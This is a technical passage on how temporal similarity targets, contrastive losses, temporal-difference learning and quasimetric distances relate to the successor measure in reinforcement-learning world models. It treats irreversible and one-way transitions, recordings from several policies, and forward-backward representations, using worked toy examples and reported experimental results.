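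With four or more coordinates, the other similarities can still match their targets. The four states are then almost at right angles to one another, and which ones are neighbours shows only in the third decimal place of the inner products. With only two coordinates, the outcome is worse, because training would lead to an embedding that merges neighbours, with A and B at (1, 0) and C and D at (0, 1), rather than to the square. For each state, the squared errors with the three others add up to 0.98 for the merged embedding and 1.01 for the square. Most of the square's error comes from giving opposite states an inner product of −1 when the target is close to 0.

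Fixed length causes this, rather than the temporal target as such. Expanding the loss gives

L = E[s(x_i, x_j)²] − 2E[γ^|i−j| s(x_i, x_j)] + a constant

In a long trajectory, two random moments are usually far apart and their states almost independent, so these pairs serve as negatives and the first term is the negative term of the squared contrastive loss. The second term rewards similarity between states a short time apart, in either order, with a weight proportional to 1/T. If the length of the vectors were unconstrained, the embedding would shrink as T grew but keep the shape that the contrastive loss gives it.

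Centring restores much of this freedom, because all the vectors can share one large coordinate, which centring removes, and differ slightly in the others. On the ring, the centred targets multiplied by T approach 17/3, −1 and −11/3, and vectors of length 1 can match them for large T if there are enough coordinates. However, step 1 of the proof no longer applies as it stands, because the error for one pair of frames now depends on every other frame in the clip. This dependence hardly matters for very long clips, whose average is nearly that of the whole chain, but it can matter for short clips, whose averages may differ more.

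Short clips also change the target itself. In the extreme case, T = 2, two different states can share a clip only if one directly follows the other. The gap is then 1, so their target is exactly γ, however often that transition happens. A rare transition gives its pair little weight in the loss but doesn't change its target, because R_T is an average over only the occasions when both states occur.

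With SpecWM's discount, exp(−1/7) or 0.867, the ring's targets change with clip length as follows:

| Clip length T | Same state | Neighbour | Opposite state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.956 | 0.867 | never in one clip |
| 23 | 0.531 | 0.406 | 0.333 |
| 1,000 | 0.0198 | 0.0129 | 0.0099 |
| Limit of T × target | 20.1 | 13.0 | 10.0 |

Dividing the limits by 23 would predict 0.87, 0.57 and 0.43 for SpecWM's clips, well above the true values of 0.53, 0.41 and 0.33. The true values rank the states in the same order as the limits, but with weaker contrasts. At 23 frames, a state's target with itself is 1.31 times its target with a neighbour, compared with 1.54 times in the limit.

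The ring is a favourable case, because within a few steps the walker's position depends little on where it started. The two halls from the previous section are harder, because the walker stays in the same hall with probability 0.9 at each step. With the same discount of 0.867, the successor density between two different positions is 2.07 times as high within a hall as across halls. In clips of two frames, both kinds of pair have a target of 0.867, so the ratio is 1. In clips of 23 frames, the target is 0.45 within a hall and 0.32 across halls, a ratio of 1.41.

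A robot's state space is far larger than either example, and two particular states may rarely appear in the same clip, with a similar gap each time they do. The target is then close to γ raised to the typical gap. It reflects how long the robot took to get from one state to the other when it did so, and depends little on how likely it was to get there. It therefore isn't the successor density, though it may still be a good signal for planning.

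The contrastive losses supply the missing comparison by drawing negatives at random. They draw two states independently, whether or not the states share a clip, and so measure how often the two would be paired by chance. The target of the squared contrastive loss is the full ratio of 2.07, provided that the two halls have the same discount and the recordings are long enough to contain the time gaps it samples.

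SpecWM's training includes something similar in one of its three environments, CALVIN, where blocks often stay put for a whole clip. Molin and colleagues add eight frames from the same recording to each clip, sampled from 300 to 3,000 simulator frames away. They also average two kernels, with bandwidths of 7 and 45 sampled frames. Before centring and rescaling, the target for an added frame is about 0.26 at the near end and below 0.001 at the far end, so the farthest frames act almost as negatives, though only within one recording. Since R_T in the theorem is an average of the target, its limit with these two kernels would be the average of two successor densities, with discounts of 0.867 and 0.978.

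A further difference is that the theorem leaves out the predictor, whose loss also changes the encoder. Molin and colleagues call their setting idealised, and the calculation supports that description. The theorem identifies what the encoder would learn from long recordings, but the encoder learns a flatter version of this from 23-frame clips.

### Bootstrapping and self-prediction

Temporal-difference learning reaches the successor density from single transitions. Let m(x, z) be the density with visits counted from step 1. It satisfies the Bellman equation

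m(x, z) = P(x, z)/μ(z) + γE[m(x′, z)]

where x′ is the state after x. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, write the density as an inner product F(x)·B(z) and minimise the squared difference between the two sides, averaged over independent draws of x and z. For a single policy, expanding the square gives

E[(F(x)·B(z) − γF̄(x′)·B̄(z))²] − 2E[F(x)·B(x′)] + a constant

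The bars mark slowly updated copies that training treats as fixed. The unknown ratio P(x, z)/μ(z) cancels out, as in the density update of Blier and colleagues. Setting F and B to zero doesn't solve the equation, so this loss needs no separate protection against collapse to zero.

With γ = 0, the formula is the squared contrastive loss with two encoders. Lawson and colleagues let the learner follow the recorded trajectory for n steps before it relies on its own estimate. As n goes to infinity, the bootstrapped term vanishes and the formula again becomes the squared contrastive loss, but with discounted gaps and a different weight on the positive pairs.

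Latent self-prediction uses neither negatives nor a Bellman equation. A predictor receives the embedding of the present state and tries to output the embedding of a later one, which training holds fixed as a target. Most versions predict one step ahead, and in theory capture P. Lawson and colleagues draw the gap at random with discounted probabilities, so that the later state is distributed as (1 − γ)M, and call the method BYOL-γ. They prove that, in a linear model, training approximates the factorisation

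(1 − γ)M ≈ ΦΨΦᵀ

where each row of Φ is the embedding of a state and Ψ is the predictor.

P and M have the same eigenvectors, so in theory the one-step version could find the same coordinates, but learning them that way is harder. When little changes from one step to the next, P is close to the identity and many of its eigenvalues are close to 1. Eigenvalues of 0.99 and 0.95, for example, differ by only 4%. With γ = 0.99, the corresponding eigenvalues of M are about 50 and 17, so it is much clearer which eigenvector a small embedding should keep.

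The proof for BYOL-γ requires more assumptions than the contrastive derivations do. The embedding must start with perpendicular columns of length 1, the predictor must reach its optimum before each small change to the encoder, and all states must be equally common in the data. The transition matrix must also be symmetric, which excludes environments where a move is more likely in one direction than in the other.

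## When transitions run mostly one way

Several of the results so far hold only for reversible chains, which pass from x to x′ as often as from x′ to x. Suppose instead that the walker on the ring moves only clockwise, from A to B to C to D and back to A. At each step it moves with probability 1/2 and otherwise stays put. It still spends a quarter of its time in each state.

Before this walker reaches a target, each extra clockwise move multiplies M by the same factor. With γ = 0.8, the forward Bellman equation for A and C is M(A, C) = 0.8[M(A, C)/2 + M(B, C)/2], so M(A, C) is two thirds of M(B, C). The row for A is then as follows:

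| | to A | to B | to C | to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way walker | 27/13 | 18/13 | 12/13 | 8/13 |
| Two-way walker | 7/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| One-way walker, both directions averaged | 27/13 | 1 | 12/13 | 1 |

From A, the one-way walker makes more than twice as many discounted visits to B as to D. A symmetric similarity can't represent this because it has to give each pair of states the same score in both directions. Averaging 18/13 from A to B with 8/13 from B to A gives 1. The average for A and D is also 1, so the scores no longer show which way the walker moves.

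Some of the layout is also lost. After averaging, the opposite state scores 0.92 and a neighbour scores 1, a much smaller difference than for the two-way walker. As γ approaches 1, squared distances in an embedding of the averaged successor density approach the commute time, which is the average number of steps from one state to another and back. On a one-way ring, the round trip between any two states is exactly one lap, which takes 8 steps on average, so in the limit all four states are equally far apart.

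When a glass falls off a table and breaks, the last frame before the fall and the first frame after the break are one step apart. SpecWM's temporal target therefore gives them a similarity of 0.87 before centring, the same as two consecutive frames of a glass sliding across the table. The target does not encode that the break is permanent.

Whether a chain is reversible doesn't depend on whether an agent can undo its actions. Suppose a whole glass breaks with probability 0.1 at each step, and someone replaces a broken one with probability 0.3. The glass is whole three quarters of the time, and breakages and replacements are equally common, at 0.075 per step. This two-state chain is therefore reversible, even though the agent can't mend a glass. If we divide "whole" into "in the middle of the table" and "at the edge", and the glass always moves from the middle to the edge to the floor before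 someone replaces it, we get a one-way ring with three states. If nobody ever replaces the glass, the chain isn't irreducible. The long-run share of every unbroken state is then zero, so the successor density for those states is undefined.

### What survives averaging

The theorem about the temporal kernel doesn't require a reversible chain. The kernel's limit adds the successor densities in both directions. On the one-way ring, this limit is 12.6 for a state with itself, 8 for a neighbour and 7.4 for the opposite state.

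A single encoder can match this limit if it has enough coordinates, because γ^|i−j| is itself an inner product. Give each moment i a list of numbers, with √(1 − γ²) γ^(i−m) for every moment m up to i, however early, and 0 for every later moment. The inner product of the lists for i and j is

(1 − γ²)(γ^|i−j| + γ^(|i−j|+2) + γ^(|i−j|+4) + …) = γ^|i−j|

Adding up the lists for all the moments when the walker is at x, then dividing by μ(x), gives a vector for state x. Over a long recording, the inner products of these state vectors are proportional to the theorem's limit. The argument does not depend on which way the walker tends to go.

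Graph drawing survives as well. Giorgi and colleagues define a Laplacian for any irreducible, aperiodic chain by averaging P with its time reversal P*:

L = I − (P + P*)/2, where P*(x, x′) = μ(x′)P(x′, x)/μ(x)

P* contains the transition probabilities of the recording played backwards. Graph drawing already estimates the eigenvectors of (P + P*)/2, because its objective averages the squared change (f(x) − f(x′))² over successive states, and reversing the recording doesn't affect that average. For the one-way ring, (P + P*)/2 is the transition matrix of the original two-way walker. Graph drawing therefore places both walkers' states at the corners of the same square, and so does the squared contrastive loss on successive states if it uses a single encoder.

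Wu and colleagues defined their Laplacian for functions whose inner products are weighted by μ, and Giorgi and colleagues found two later papers that had copied or simplified the formula without the weighting. Gomez and colleagues give a correct general version in their appendix, but in the main text they average P with its plain transpose. For the glass that someone replaces, the rows of this average sum to 1.1 and 0.9 instead of 1, so the constant column is no longer an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0. Touati and colleagues divide by μ but leave out the weighting that should cancel the division, which gives row sums of 1.6 and 3.2. Neither error is likely to have affected any results. The training methods estimate the right matrix regardless of the formula in the text, and all three formulas have the same eigenvectors if all states are equally common, as in most of the gridworlds in question.

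Averaging P with its time reversal is a different operation from averaging M with its time reversal. Seabrook and Wiskott call the time-reversed M the predecessor representation, since it counts discounted visits in the past. Averaging it with M symmetrises the transitions at every time lag separately. Symmetrising P once and computing M from the result gives the numbers for the two-way walker. The averaged M of the one-way walker is instead the successor matrix of a third walker, who stays put with probability 1/3, moves to each neighbour with probability 1/4 and jumps straight across the ring with probability 1/6. Seabrook and Wiskott say it is unclear whether such a walker exists for every chain.

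Both versions have the same eigenvectors on the ring because of its symmetry, but in general the eigenvectors differ too. When they do, an encoder trained on successive states and one trained on discounted gaps can learn different coordinates from the same recording.

A symmetric embedding can also predict values that depend on direction. If the reward is at A, the one-way walker's values are 27/13 at A, 18/13 at D, 12/13 at C and 8/13 at B. D is worth more than B because A is the next state after D. B and D are equally far from A in the square, so no function of distance to A can separate them, but a weighted sum of the coordinates can give the vertical coordinate a negative weight, which lowers B and raises D. The best weighted sum of a constant and the square's two coordinates predicts 1.63 for D and 0.87 for B. Its errors all have size 1/4, as they do for the two-way walker, but here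 they are large enough to wrongly put B above C. Adding the alternating coordinate removes them. The fitted weights encode the direction, so it has to be learned again for each reward.

### Eigenvectors with complex numbers

Without averaging, the eigenvectors of P are no longer ordinary coordinates. Applying the one-way walker's P to the horizontal coordinate (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (1/2, −1/2, −1/2, 1/2), which is half the horizontal coordinate minus half the vertical one. P now shrinks the plane of the square and rotates it by 45 degrees, so every direction in the plane changes.

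Two of the eigenvectors of this rotation need complex numbers. One is (1, i, −1, −i), where i is the square root of −1, and its eigenvalue is (1 + i)/2. The eigenvalue map from P to M still works and gives (15 + 10i)/13. But Seabrook and Wiskott note that eigenvectors can easily be drawn as maps of the states and ranked by their eigenvalues only when the numbers are real. On the ring we can use the real and imaginary parts, which are the two coordinates of the square, but a network trained to produce real eigenvectors of P can find only the constant and the alternating one.

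Averaging P and P* with more weight on P would keep some of the direction, but Seabrook and Wiskott point out that this generally brings back the complex eigenvalues.

### Separate vectors for start and target

The most direct fix is to use two encoders, which give each state one vector φ(x) as a start and another, ψ(x), as a target. The best scores φ(x)·ψ(y) then come from a singular value decomposition, which doesn't need a symmetric matrix.

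On the one-way ring, the decomposition again has a constant coordinate and an alternating coordinate, with a plane in between. The start vectors form the usual square in the plane, and the target vectors form the same square turned back by about 34 degrees. The start vector of A is 56 degrees from the target vector of B but 124 degrees from that of D, so the score from A to B is higher than the score from A to D.

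Besides requiring a second network, this approach gives each state two vectors, so a user who wants to fit a linear probe or find the nearest recorded state must choose between the two sets or combine them. The scores also don't behave like distances. If we count visits from step 1, the entry from A to B is 1.73 and the entry from A to itself is 1.35, so A is "closer" to B than to itself. The scores can also be inconsistent along a route. A network may learn that B is easy to reach from A and C from B, but still give a low score from A to C if the two never occurred in the same trajectory.

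### The successor distance

Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, turn the successor matrix into a distance with a direction:

d(x, y) = log[M(y, y)/M(x, y)]

This distance equals −log E[γ^T], by the earlier relation between M and the hitting time T. It is zero from a state to itself and positive otherwise. It ignores how long the walker stays at the target, so a doorway and an armchair that take equally long to reach are equally far away. If the walker always arrives in exactly T steps, the distance is T × log(1/γ), which is proportional to the number of steps.

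The triangle inequality, d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), follows from comparing two arrival times at z. When the walker goes from x to y and then on to z, its first arrival at z is no later than its arrival via y, and is earlier if it passed through z before reaching y. The average discount on first arrival at z is therefore at least the average discount for the trip via y. Because the chain is Markov, what happens after y doesn't depend on how the walker got there, so the average discount for the trip via y is the product of the average discounts for its two parts. Taking −log turns the product into a sum and reverses the inequality. A distance that obeys the triangle inequality but may differ between directions is called a quasimetric.

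On the one-way ring, the distances from A are 0.41 to B, 0.81 to C and 1.22 to D. Distances add exactly along the ring because every route from A to C goes through B. The distance from B back to A is 1.22, three times the distance from A to B.

The distance combines time with probability, so a state that takes more steps to reach can have a smaller distance if the walker is more likely to reach it. Myers and colleagues give an example equivalent to a building with two corridors. From the entrance, the walker enters the left or the right corridor with equal probability, and on the next step it reaches the exit, where it stays. With γ = 0.8, the distance from the entrance is 0.92 to the left corridor but only 0.45 to the exit, which takes two steps to reach but is certain. The distance from the exit back to the entrance is infinite. An infinite distance makes sense for an irreversible change,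 such as a glass breaking, but no network with finite outputs can represent it exactly. Myers and colleagues list infinite distances as a limitation, along with the theory's restriction to discrete states.

The method learns the distance by contrastive learning with random discounted gaps. Ordinary InfoNCE leaves an arbitrary term c(x) in the score for each start x, so scores from different starts can't be compared. The method therefore uses a loss that trains the model both to pick the right target for each start and to pick the right start for each target. This reduces the arbitrary term to a single constant, which cancels when we take the score from y to itself minus the score from x to y, leaving the successor distance from x to y.

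They then make the network obey the triangle inequality by construction. In one version the score is c(y) − d(x, y), where c is a free function of the target, and the distance has the form

d(x, y) = maxᵢ max(0, aᵢ(x) − aᵢ(y)) + |b(x) − b(y)|

with a and b as learned vectors. The first part supplies the direction. It is flexible enough to represent any quasimetric on a finite set of states if it has one coordinate for each state z, equal to d(x, z). By the triangle inequality, no difference d(x, z) − d(y, z) is larger than d(x, y), and the coordinate for z = y attains it. A practical network has far fewer coordinates than states, so it can only approximate most quasimetrics.

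In a simple navigation task whose recordings all ran in fixed directions, agents using this distance reached about 80% of goals, compared with around 50% for the best earlier method. The version above also beat two closely related methods on all six tasks in which a simulated walking robot navigated one of three mazes. On one of the two tasks in the largest maze, it succeeded in 74.5% of trials, compared with 54.1% for contrastive learning with two encoders and 51.5% for a method that uses the same kind of quasimetric network to learn travel times. All the networks in the robot comparison were small. Both of the other methods could already represent direction, so the experiments are stronger evidence for the value of the triangle inequality than for the value of representing direction. The distances here are for the policy that made the recording, but Myers and colleagues also define a version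 that takes the smallest distance any policy could achieve.

### A symmetric distance with a height

Hu (2026), in *The Sense Paradigm for World Models*, keeps one vector per state and changes only the way of comparing two vectors:

d(x → y) = Σᵢ max(0, hᵢ(y) − hᵢ(x))

Only coordinates that increase from x to y count. Let H(x) be the sum of the coordinates of h(x), which Hu calls the height of the state. The same distance is then

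d(x → y) = ½ Σᵢ |hᵢ(y) − hᵢ(x)| + ½ [H(y) − H(x)]

The first part is an ordinary symmetric distance, and the second makes the distance down shorter than the distance up. The encoder trains on pairs of states from the same trajectory, with the second state drawn uniformly at random from the steps after the first. Its contrastive loss uses −d as the score. A tipped cup often appears as a later state for an upright one, but never the reverse, so training places the tipped cup lower and makes the distance back up large, without anyone labelling the accident.

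Heights cannot describe a loop that is travelled mostly in one direction. The difference between d(x → y) and d(y → x) is H(y) − H(x), and these differences sum to zero around any closed loop. On the one-way ring, every clockwise move is easier than its opposite, so each state would have to be lower than the one before it, and the starting state would have to be lower than itself. For contrastive learning with discounted gaps, the ideal scores for the two directions differ by log(18/8), or 0.81, at each of the four moves, which adds up to 3.24 rather than zero. The arbitrary term c(x) also cancels around the loop, so it cannot account for this total. Hu acknowledges that the fit is exact only when the ideal scores have the right form, and argues that this is the form required to represent irreversibility. The argument holds for breaking and spilling, which cannot be undone, but not for a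 roundabout or a walking gait, where the agent returns to every state but always in the same order.

Hu tested the method on four small simulated worlds, each with one kind of irreversible event. A hard push may tip over a cup in Cup, the agent can walk off an edge in Cliff or push a box against a wall in Sokoban, and a pole can fall in Pendulum. In the most informative comparison, Hu replaced the directed distance with Σᵢ |hᵢ(y) − hᵢ(x)| and left the rest of the training unchanged. The detection score below is the probability that a random irreversible transition has a longer return distance than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance. The last two columns show how often planning towards the most distant goals ended in an irreversible event.

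| | Detection, symmetric | Detection, directed | Accidents, symmetric | Accidents, directed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.79 | 1.00 | 33% | 0% |
| Cliff | 0.86 | 1.00 | 7% | 0% |
| Sokoban | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1% | 0% |
| Pendulum | 0.43 | 0.95 | 20% | 22% |

The planner minimises the distance to the goal plus the distance back. The heights cancel in this sum, leaving only the symmetric part, so the planner doesn't use the direction and the gain in Cup and Cliff must come from training. A symmetric distance has to bring the tipped cup close to the upright one, because one often follows the other. A directed distance can keep them apart by making the way down short and the way back long. Cup and Cliff are toy worlds built around irreversible events, with 32-by-32 images and three training runs each, so the results show that direction can matter but not how often it does elsewhere.

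### When a symmetric embedding is enough

A symmetric embedding is simpler to train and use. Each state has one vector, ordinary distances and linear probes work without further choices, and the eigenvectors have a clear meaning if the chain is reversible. When most moves can be undone about as easily as they are made, averaging the two directions loses little information.

*Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence for this. To encourage exploration, they reward an agent at each step according to the successor distance between its current state and the nearest state it has already visited in the same episode. In grid worlds with rooms, doors and keys, their method learned faster than earlier exploration methods. When they removed the directed part of the distance network, performance barely changed. They attribute this to the environments,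 where transitions are mostly more symmetric than not, and keep the directed version as their default only for generality.

Whether an embedding needs to encode direction depends on the task as well as the environment. A novelty reward depends only on whether the agent has gone somewhere new, and a rough distance is enough to measure that. An agent choosing whether to push a glass nearer the edge has to know whether it can return to the earlier state. Encoding direction isn't always enough for such choices. In Pendulum, it raised the detection score from 0.43 to 0.95, but the pole fell just as often.

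## How the data-collecting behaviour shapes the embedding

The link between temporal similarity and the successor measure assumes one fixed policy, recorded for long enough that each state appears as often as it would in the long run. Real recordings seldom meet this condition. Several people may have driven the same robot differently, and someone usually resets the scene before each attempt. Even when the condition holds, the recording covers only that policy's behaviour, and an agent with a new goal needs to know what else it could do.

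### Observed gaps and shortest paths

Suppose a kitchen and a dining room share a door, but the cleaner always leaves the kitchen through the garden and walks round the house. In every recording the two rooms are many steps apart, so an embedding trained on time gaps will place them far apart. The same happens on the ring if the walker can move either way but only goes clockwise and stays put half the time. It then takes 6 steps on average to get from A to D, although they are neighbours.

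A few exceptions hardly change the average. If the walker at A goes straight to D with probability 0.01 and clockwise with probability 0.49, the average gap falls only to 5.92 steps, even though the recording now contains moves from A to D in a single step.

Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, estimate shortest paths from the same kind of recording. Their network can only produce quasimetrics. If every step costs 1, training solves this problem:

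maximise E[d(x, g)] over random states x and goals g,
subject to d(x, x′) ≤ 1 for every recorded transition from x to x′

A path of k recorded transitions from x to g limits d(x, g) to at most k by the triangle inequality, even if the transitions come from different trajectories. The shortest such path sets the tightest limit. Maximising the distances raises each one to its limit, and all of them can reach their limits at once because shortest-path lengths are themselves a quasimetric. Wang and colleagues compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains, where the shortest chain determines how far apart they can go.

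For the walker that only goes clockwise, this gives a distance of 3 from A to D, since waiting time is not counted. The method finds the shortest path using only recorded transitions, so the distance stays at 3 unless the data include at least one move directly from A to D, which reduces it to 1.

The theory also assumes that an action taken in a given state always has the same outcome. If the move from A to D was a lucky slip on a wet floor, the method treats it as something the agent can do at will. The practical version can make the opposite error and ignore a shortcut, because it limits the average squared violation of the constraint to ε² instead of enforcing the constraint for each transition. In the example, the move from A to D makes up about 0.25% of the transitions, so leaving its distance at 3 adds only 0.01 to the average. A tolerance of ε = 0.11 would let the network leave that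 distance uncorrected.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to build up speed to climb a hill. They divided position and velocity into 160 bins each and collected data with a policy that chose actions at random. The table gives scores for reaching the top of the hill and nine other states, on a scale where a planner with full knowledge of the dynamics scores 100.

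| Method | Top of the hill | Nine other states |
|---|---|---|
| Quasimetric reinforcement learning | 96 | 86 |
| The same objective with a symmetric distance | 96 | 73 |
| Contrastive learning | 84 | 54 |
| Contrastive learning with a quasimetric | 84 | 72 |
| Best plan using only recorded transitions | 69 | 76 |

The contrastive method learned values that mostly resembled those of the random driver, and it didn't clearly separate the states where a good driver needs a run-up from those where it doesn't. Giving it a quasimetric raised its score on the nine other states from 54 to 72, but the score of 54 varied so much between training runs that the size of this improvement is uncertain. The remaining difference, 72 against 86, is better evidence that estimating shortest paths helps. Surprisingly, the method also beat the best plan that used only recorded transitions, probably because its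 network generalised between neighbouring bins, which a table of transitions can't do.

An embedding that describes the recorded behaviour performs worse when that behaviour suits the task poorly. In a set of mazes where a hand-written controller scores about 100, quasimetric learning averaged 142 and contrastive learning 62 with a fixed goal. With randomly chosen goals, the averages were 163 and 151. Wang and colleagues attribute contrastive learning's low fixed-goal score to the recordings, which did not come from agents trying to reach that goal.

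Molin and colleagues also tried the learned quasimetric as SpecWM's target, adding the distances in the two directions to make it symmetric. In principle this corrects for detours in the recordings, but it introduces errors from the learned distances. SpecWM planned about as well with this target as with the plain count of time steps, and which target worked better depended on the environment.

### Recordings from several policies

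Now suppose that half the trajectories on the ring go clockwise and half anticlockwise, and that each walker stays put half the time. Two ways of learning from these trajectories give different answers:

| From A, with γ = 0.8 | To itself | To each neighbour | To the opposite state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs sampled along trajectories | 27/13 | 1 | 12/13 |
| Temporal-difference learning on pooled transitions | 7/3 | 1 | 2/3 |

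The first row is the average of the two walkers' successor matrices, which has the same entries as the one-way walker's matrix averaged over both directions. Each pair of states comes from a single trajectory, in which the walker keeps its initial direction. Temporal-difference learning instead breaks the trajectories into single transitions. After a clockwise step from A to B, it uses its estimate for B in place of the rest of the trajectory, and both groups of walkers have contributed to that estimate. It therefore learns the successor matrix of the two-way walker from the earlier sections, which chooses its direction anew at every step.

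If P₁ and P₂ are the transition matrices of the two groups, the average of their k-step probabilities is (P₁^k + P₂^k)/2, while the k-step probabilities for the walker that keeps changing direction are ((P₁ + P₂)/2)^k. The two are equal for k = 1. For k = 2, the probability of going from A to C is 1/4 for each group, and so for their average, but 1/8 for the walker that keeps changing direction. Lawson and colleagues derive the general version, in which each policy's weight at a state is its share of the data there.

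The mixture of trajectories is not a Markov chain on four states, because the last move helps to predict the next one. Adding the direction of travel to the state would restore the Markov property, but the chain would have two separate parts, since no walker turns round. SpecWM's temporal target does not depend on direction, so in the limit it is the same for these recordings as for clockwise walkers alone.

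Whether to average the successor matrices or pool the transitions depends on what the agent will do. For example, bus line 1 runs from the airport through the square to the harbour, and line 2 runs from the station through the square to the university. Each line has the same number of buses, every stop is one step from the next, and each bus stays at its last stop. For a passenger who never changes buses, the average of the two lines' successor matrices is right. It gives 3.2 discounted visits from the airport to the harbour and none to the university. Pooling the transitions gives 1.6 to each, because half the buses leaving the square go to the harbour and half to the university. A passenger who can change buses needs the pooled version, because it shows that the university is reachable from the airport.

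Neither answer assumes that the passenger chooses the best bus. Quasimetric learning does, so it would put both the harbour and the university two steps from the airport. Pooling describes a passenger who forgets at the square which bus they came on and boards another at random. On the ring, the same forgetting makes the opposite state look harder to reach than it was for any recorded walker, with 2/3 visits instead of 12/13.

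### Joining parts of different trajectories

Lawson and colleagues tested whether these differences matter for goal-conditioned behaviour cloning, in which a network receives the current state and a goal and learns to reproduce the recorded action. During training, the goal is always a later state from the same trajectory, so the network is trained on trips from the airport to the square but never from the airport to the university.

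The embedding can help with such unpractised pairs. If the university's vector is close to the square's, an agent at the airport given the university as its goal will act much as if its goal were the square. Once it reaches the square, it can continue as the buses on line 2 did. Lawson and colleagues therefore added a second loss to cloning so that states that follow one another would get similar vectors, and compared four versions of this loss.

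The contrastive version samples positive pairs along trajectories and draws negatives from all the data. The airport and the university never form a positive pair but are paired as negatives, so training pushes their embeddings apart. Like the contrastive version, BYOL-γ, the self-predictive method with random discounted gaps, learns an average over policies, but it has no negatives. One-step self-prediction learns the pooled transitions correctly but does not predict further ahead. Only the temporal-difference version has the successor measure of the pooled policy as its ideal target.

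The main test used simulated robots in mazes, including a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. The recorded maze trajectories spanned at most four cells, while the test tasks required longer routes. In other tests, one of them a manipulation task, the agent saw only images. Each environment had five start-goal pairs, with 50 attempts at each. For each method, Lawson and colleagues trained ten networks in each of the five environments with state inputs and four in each of the three with image inputs. The table shows average success rates in per cent.

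| Loss added to cloning | State inputs | Image inputs | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 34 | 26 |
| One-step self-prediction | 23 | 32 | 26 |
| Contrastive | 26 | 28 | 27 |
| Temporal-difference | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| BYOL-γ | 33 | 37 | 35 |

The temporal-difference loss did better than the contrastive one, as expected from the bus example. But the temporal-difference version also received the first action as an input, and without that input its average fell from 32% to 28%, barely above the contrastive version's 27%. Giving the contrastive version the action did not change its average. The advantage of pooling is therefore less clear than it appears in the table.

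BYOL-γ did best, even though its ideal target is the average over policies. Lawson and colleagues suggest that training without negatives lets distant states stay similar. The gain also depended on the longer gaps, since setting γ to 0 alone lowered the average over seven environments from 33% to 24%. The temporal-difference loss did better in the ant mazes with state inputs, while BYOL-γ did better with the humanoid, whose state has more than twice as many numbers. So the ideal target matters less if one method is easier to train than another.

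In four of the mazes, Lawson and colleagues also measured how well similarity between embeddings matched the length of the shortest route. The correlation was 0.66 for BYOL-γ, 0.53 for the temporal-difference loss, 0.32 for the contrastive loss and 0.27 for one-step self-prediction. The methods ranked in the same order by success rate, though four methods are too few to establish a general rule.

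All the methods still had difficulty combining trajectories. Success dropped once the goal was more than four cells away, and in the largest maze, where a route could require parts of about eight trajectories, no method reached the most distant goals. Quasimetric reinforcement learning in theory finds the shortest route through all the recorded trajectories, but it averaged only 14% success over the eight environments, which suggests that training didn't get close to the optimum.

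### States that the recordings rarely show

A policy that can reach a state may still provide almost no data about it. The effect on a spectral embedding depends on how long each visit lasts as well as on the share of time the policy spends in the state. Suppose a walker in a large house enters the archive with probability 0.0001 at each step and leaves it with probability 0.01. In the long run, the walker spends about 1% of its time there. If we treat the rest of the house as one state, the chain has an eigenvalue of 0.99, so the archive gets a leading coordinate of its own, with a value of 10 there and −0.1 elsewhere. A cupboard with the same share of time, which the walker enters more often but nearly always leaves at once, has an eigenvalue close to zero. A short embedding would drop the cupboard's coordinate and merge the cupboard with the rest of the house.

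The archive's coordinate is easy to derive but hard to estimate from a recording. A walker that starts in the main house has about a 37% chance of never entering the archive in 10,000 steps. Most recordings that do include the archive contain only one or two visits, and the estimated share depends heavily on the number of visits.

Starting every episode in the same state also distorts each state's share of the data. Suppose the two-way walker on the ring always starts at A and each recording contains four states. More than half the data then comes from A, and less than a tenth from C. The transition probabilities are unchanged, so temporal-difference learning can still find the right successor matrix, but the density changes because it divides each entry by the target's share of the data.

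| From A | To itself | To each neighbour | To the opposite state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected discounted visits | 2.33 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Share of a long recording | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Density from a long recording | 9.3 | 4 | 2.7 |
| Share of the four-state episodes | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Density from the four-state episodes | 4.3 | 5.3 | 8.5 |

With short episodes, the opposite state gets the highest score and A itself the lowest, so a planner that uses the score to measure closeness would go wrong. Values are unaffected, because computing them from the density multiplies by the same shares again. The score from A to C is also seven times the score from C to A, so the density is no longer symmetric and a single encoder with inner products can't match it. The successor distance avoids both problems because it compares two scores for the same target, so the target's share cancels.

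Some regions may never occur in the same trajectory. For example, some recordings might show the ground floor of a building and others the upper floor, but none show anyone taking the stairs. The successor matrix then has zeros between the floors, and the squared contrastive loss puts their vectors at right angles. InfoNCE keeps pushing them further apart. In quasimetric learning, no recorded path limits the distance between the floors, so the ideal distance is infinite. All three methods treat a transition that was never recorded as impossible. SpecWM has no target for such pairs, so rooms on different floors may end up close together if they look alike. None of the four methods provides evidence about whether the floors are connected.

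### Representations for many policies

Forward-backward representations aim to cover the best policy for every reward instead of the one that made the recordings. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) introduced them. Each task has a vector z and a policy π_z. One network, F, embeds a state and action together with z, and another, B, embeds a target state. Training aims to satisfy two conditions at once:

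F(x, a, z)·B(x′) = M_z(x, a, x′)/ρ(x′)
π_z(x) = the action a with the largest F(x, a, z)·z

Here M_z(x, a, x′) is the discounted number of visits to x′ after the agent takes action a in state x and then follows π_z, and ρ(x′) is the share of x′ in the data. For a reward r, z is the average of r(x′)B(x′) over the data. The value of action a is the sum of M_z(x, a, x′)r(x′) over all x′. By the first condition, this sum equals F(x, a, z)·z, because the shares cancel. By the second condition, π_z always takes the action with the highest value under π_z, which is the standard test for an optimal policy. The agent can therefore act well on a new reward without further training.

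For a goal at C on the ring, z is B(C) times C's share of the data. If the solution is exact and the recordings show where each action leads from each state, the policy for this z takes the shorter way to C, whichever way the recorded walkers went. In practice, data coverage still matters, as *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, and so does the number of coordinates.

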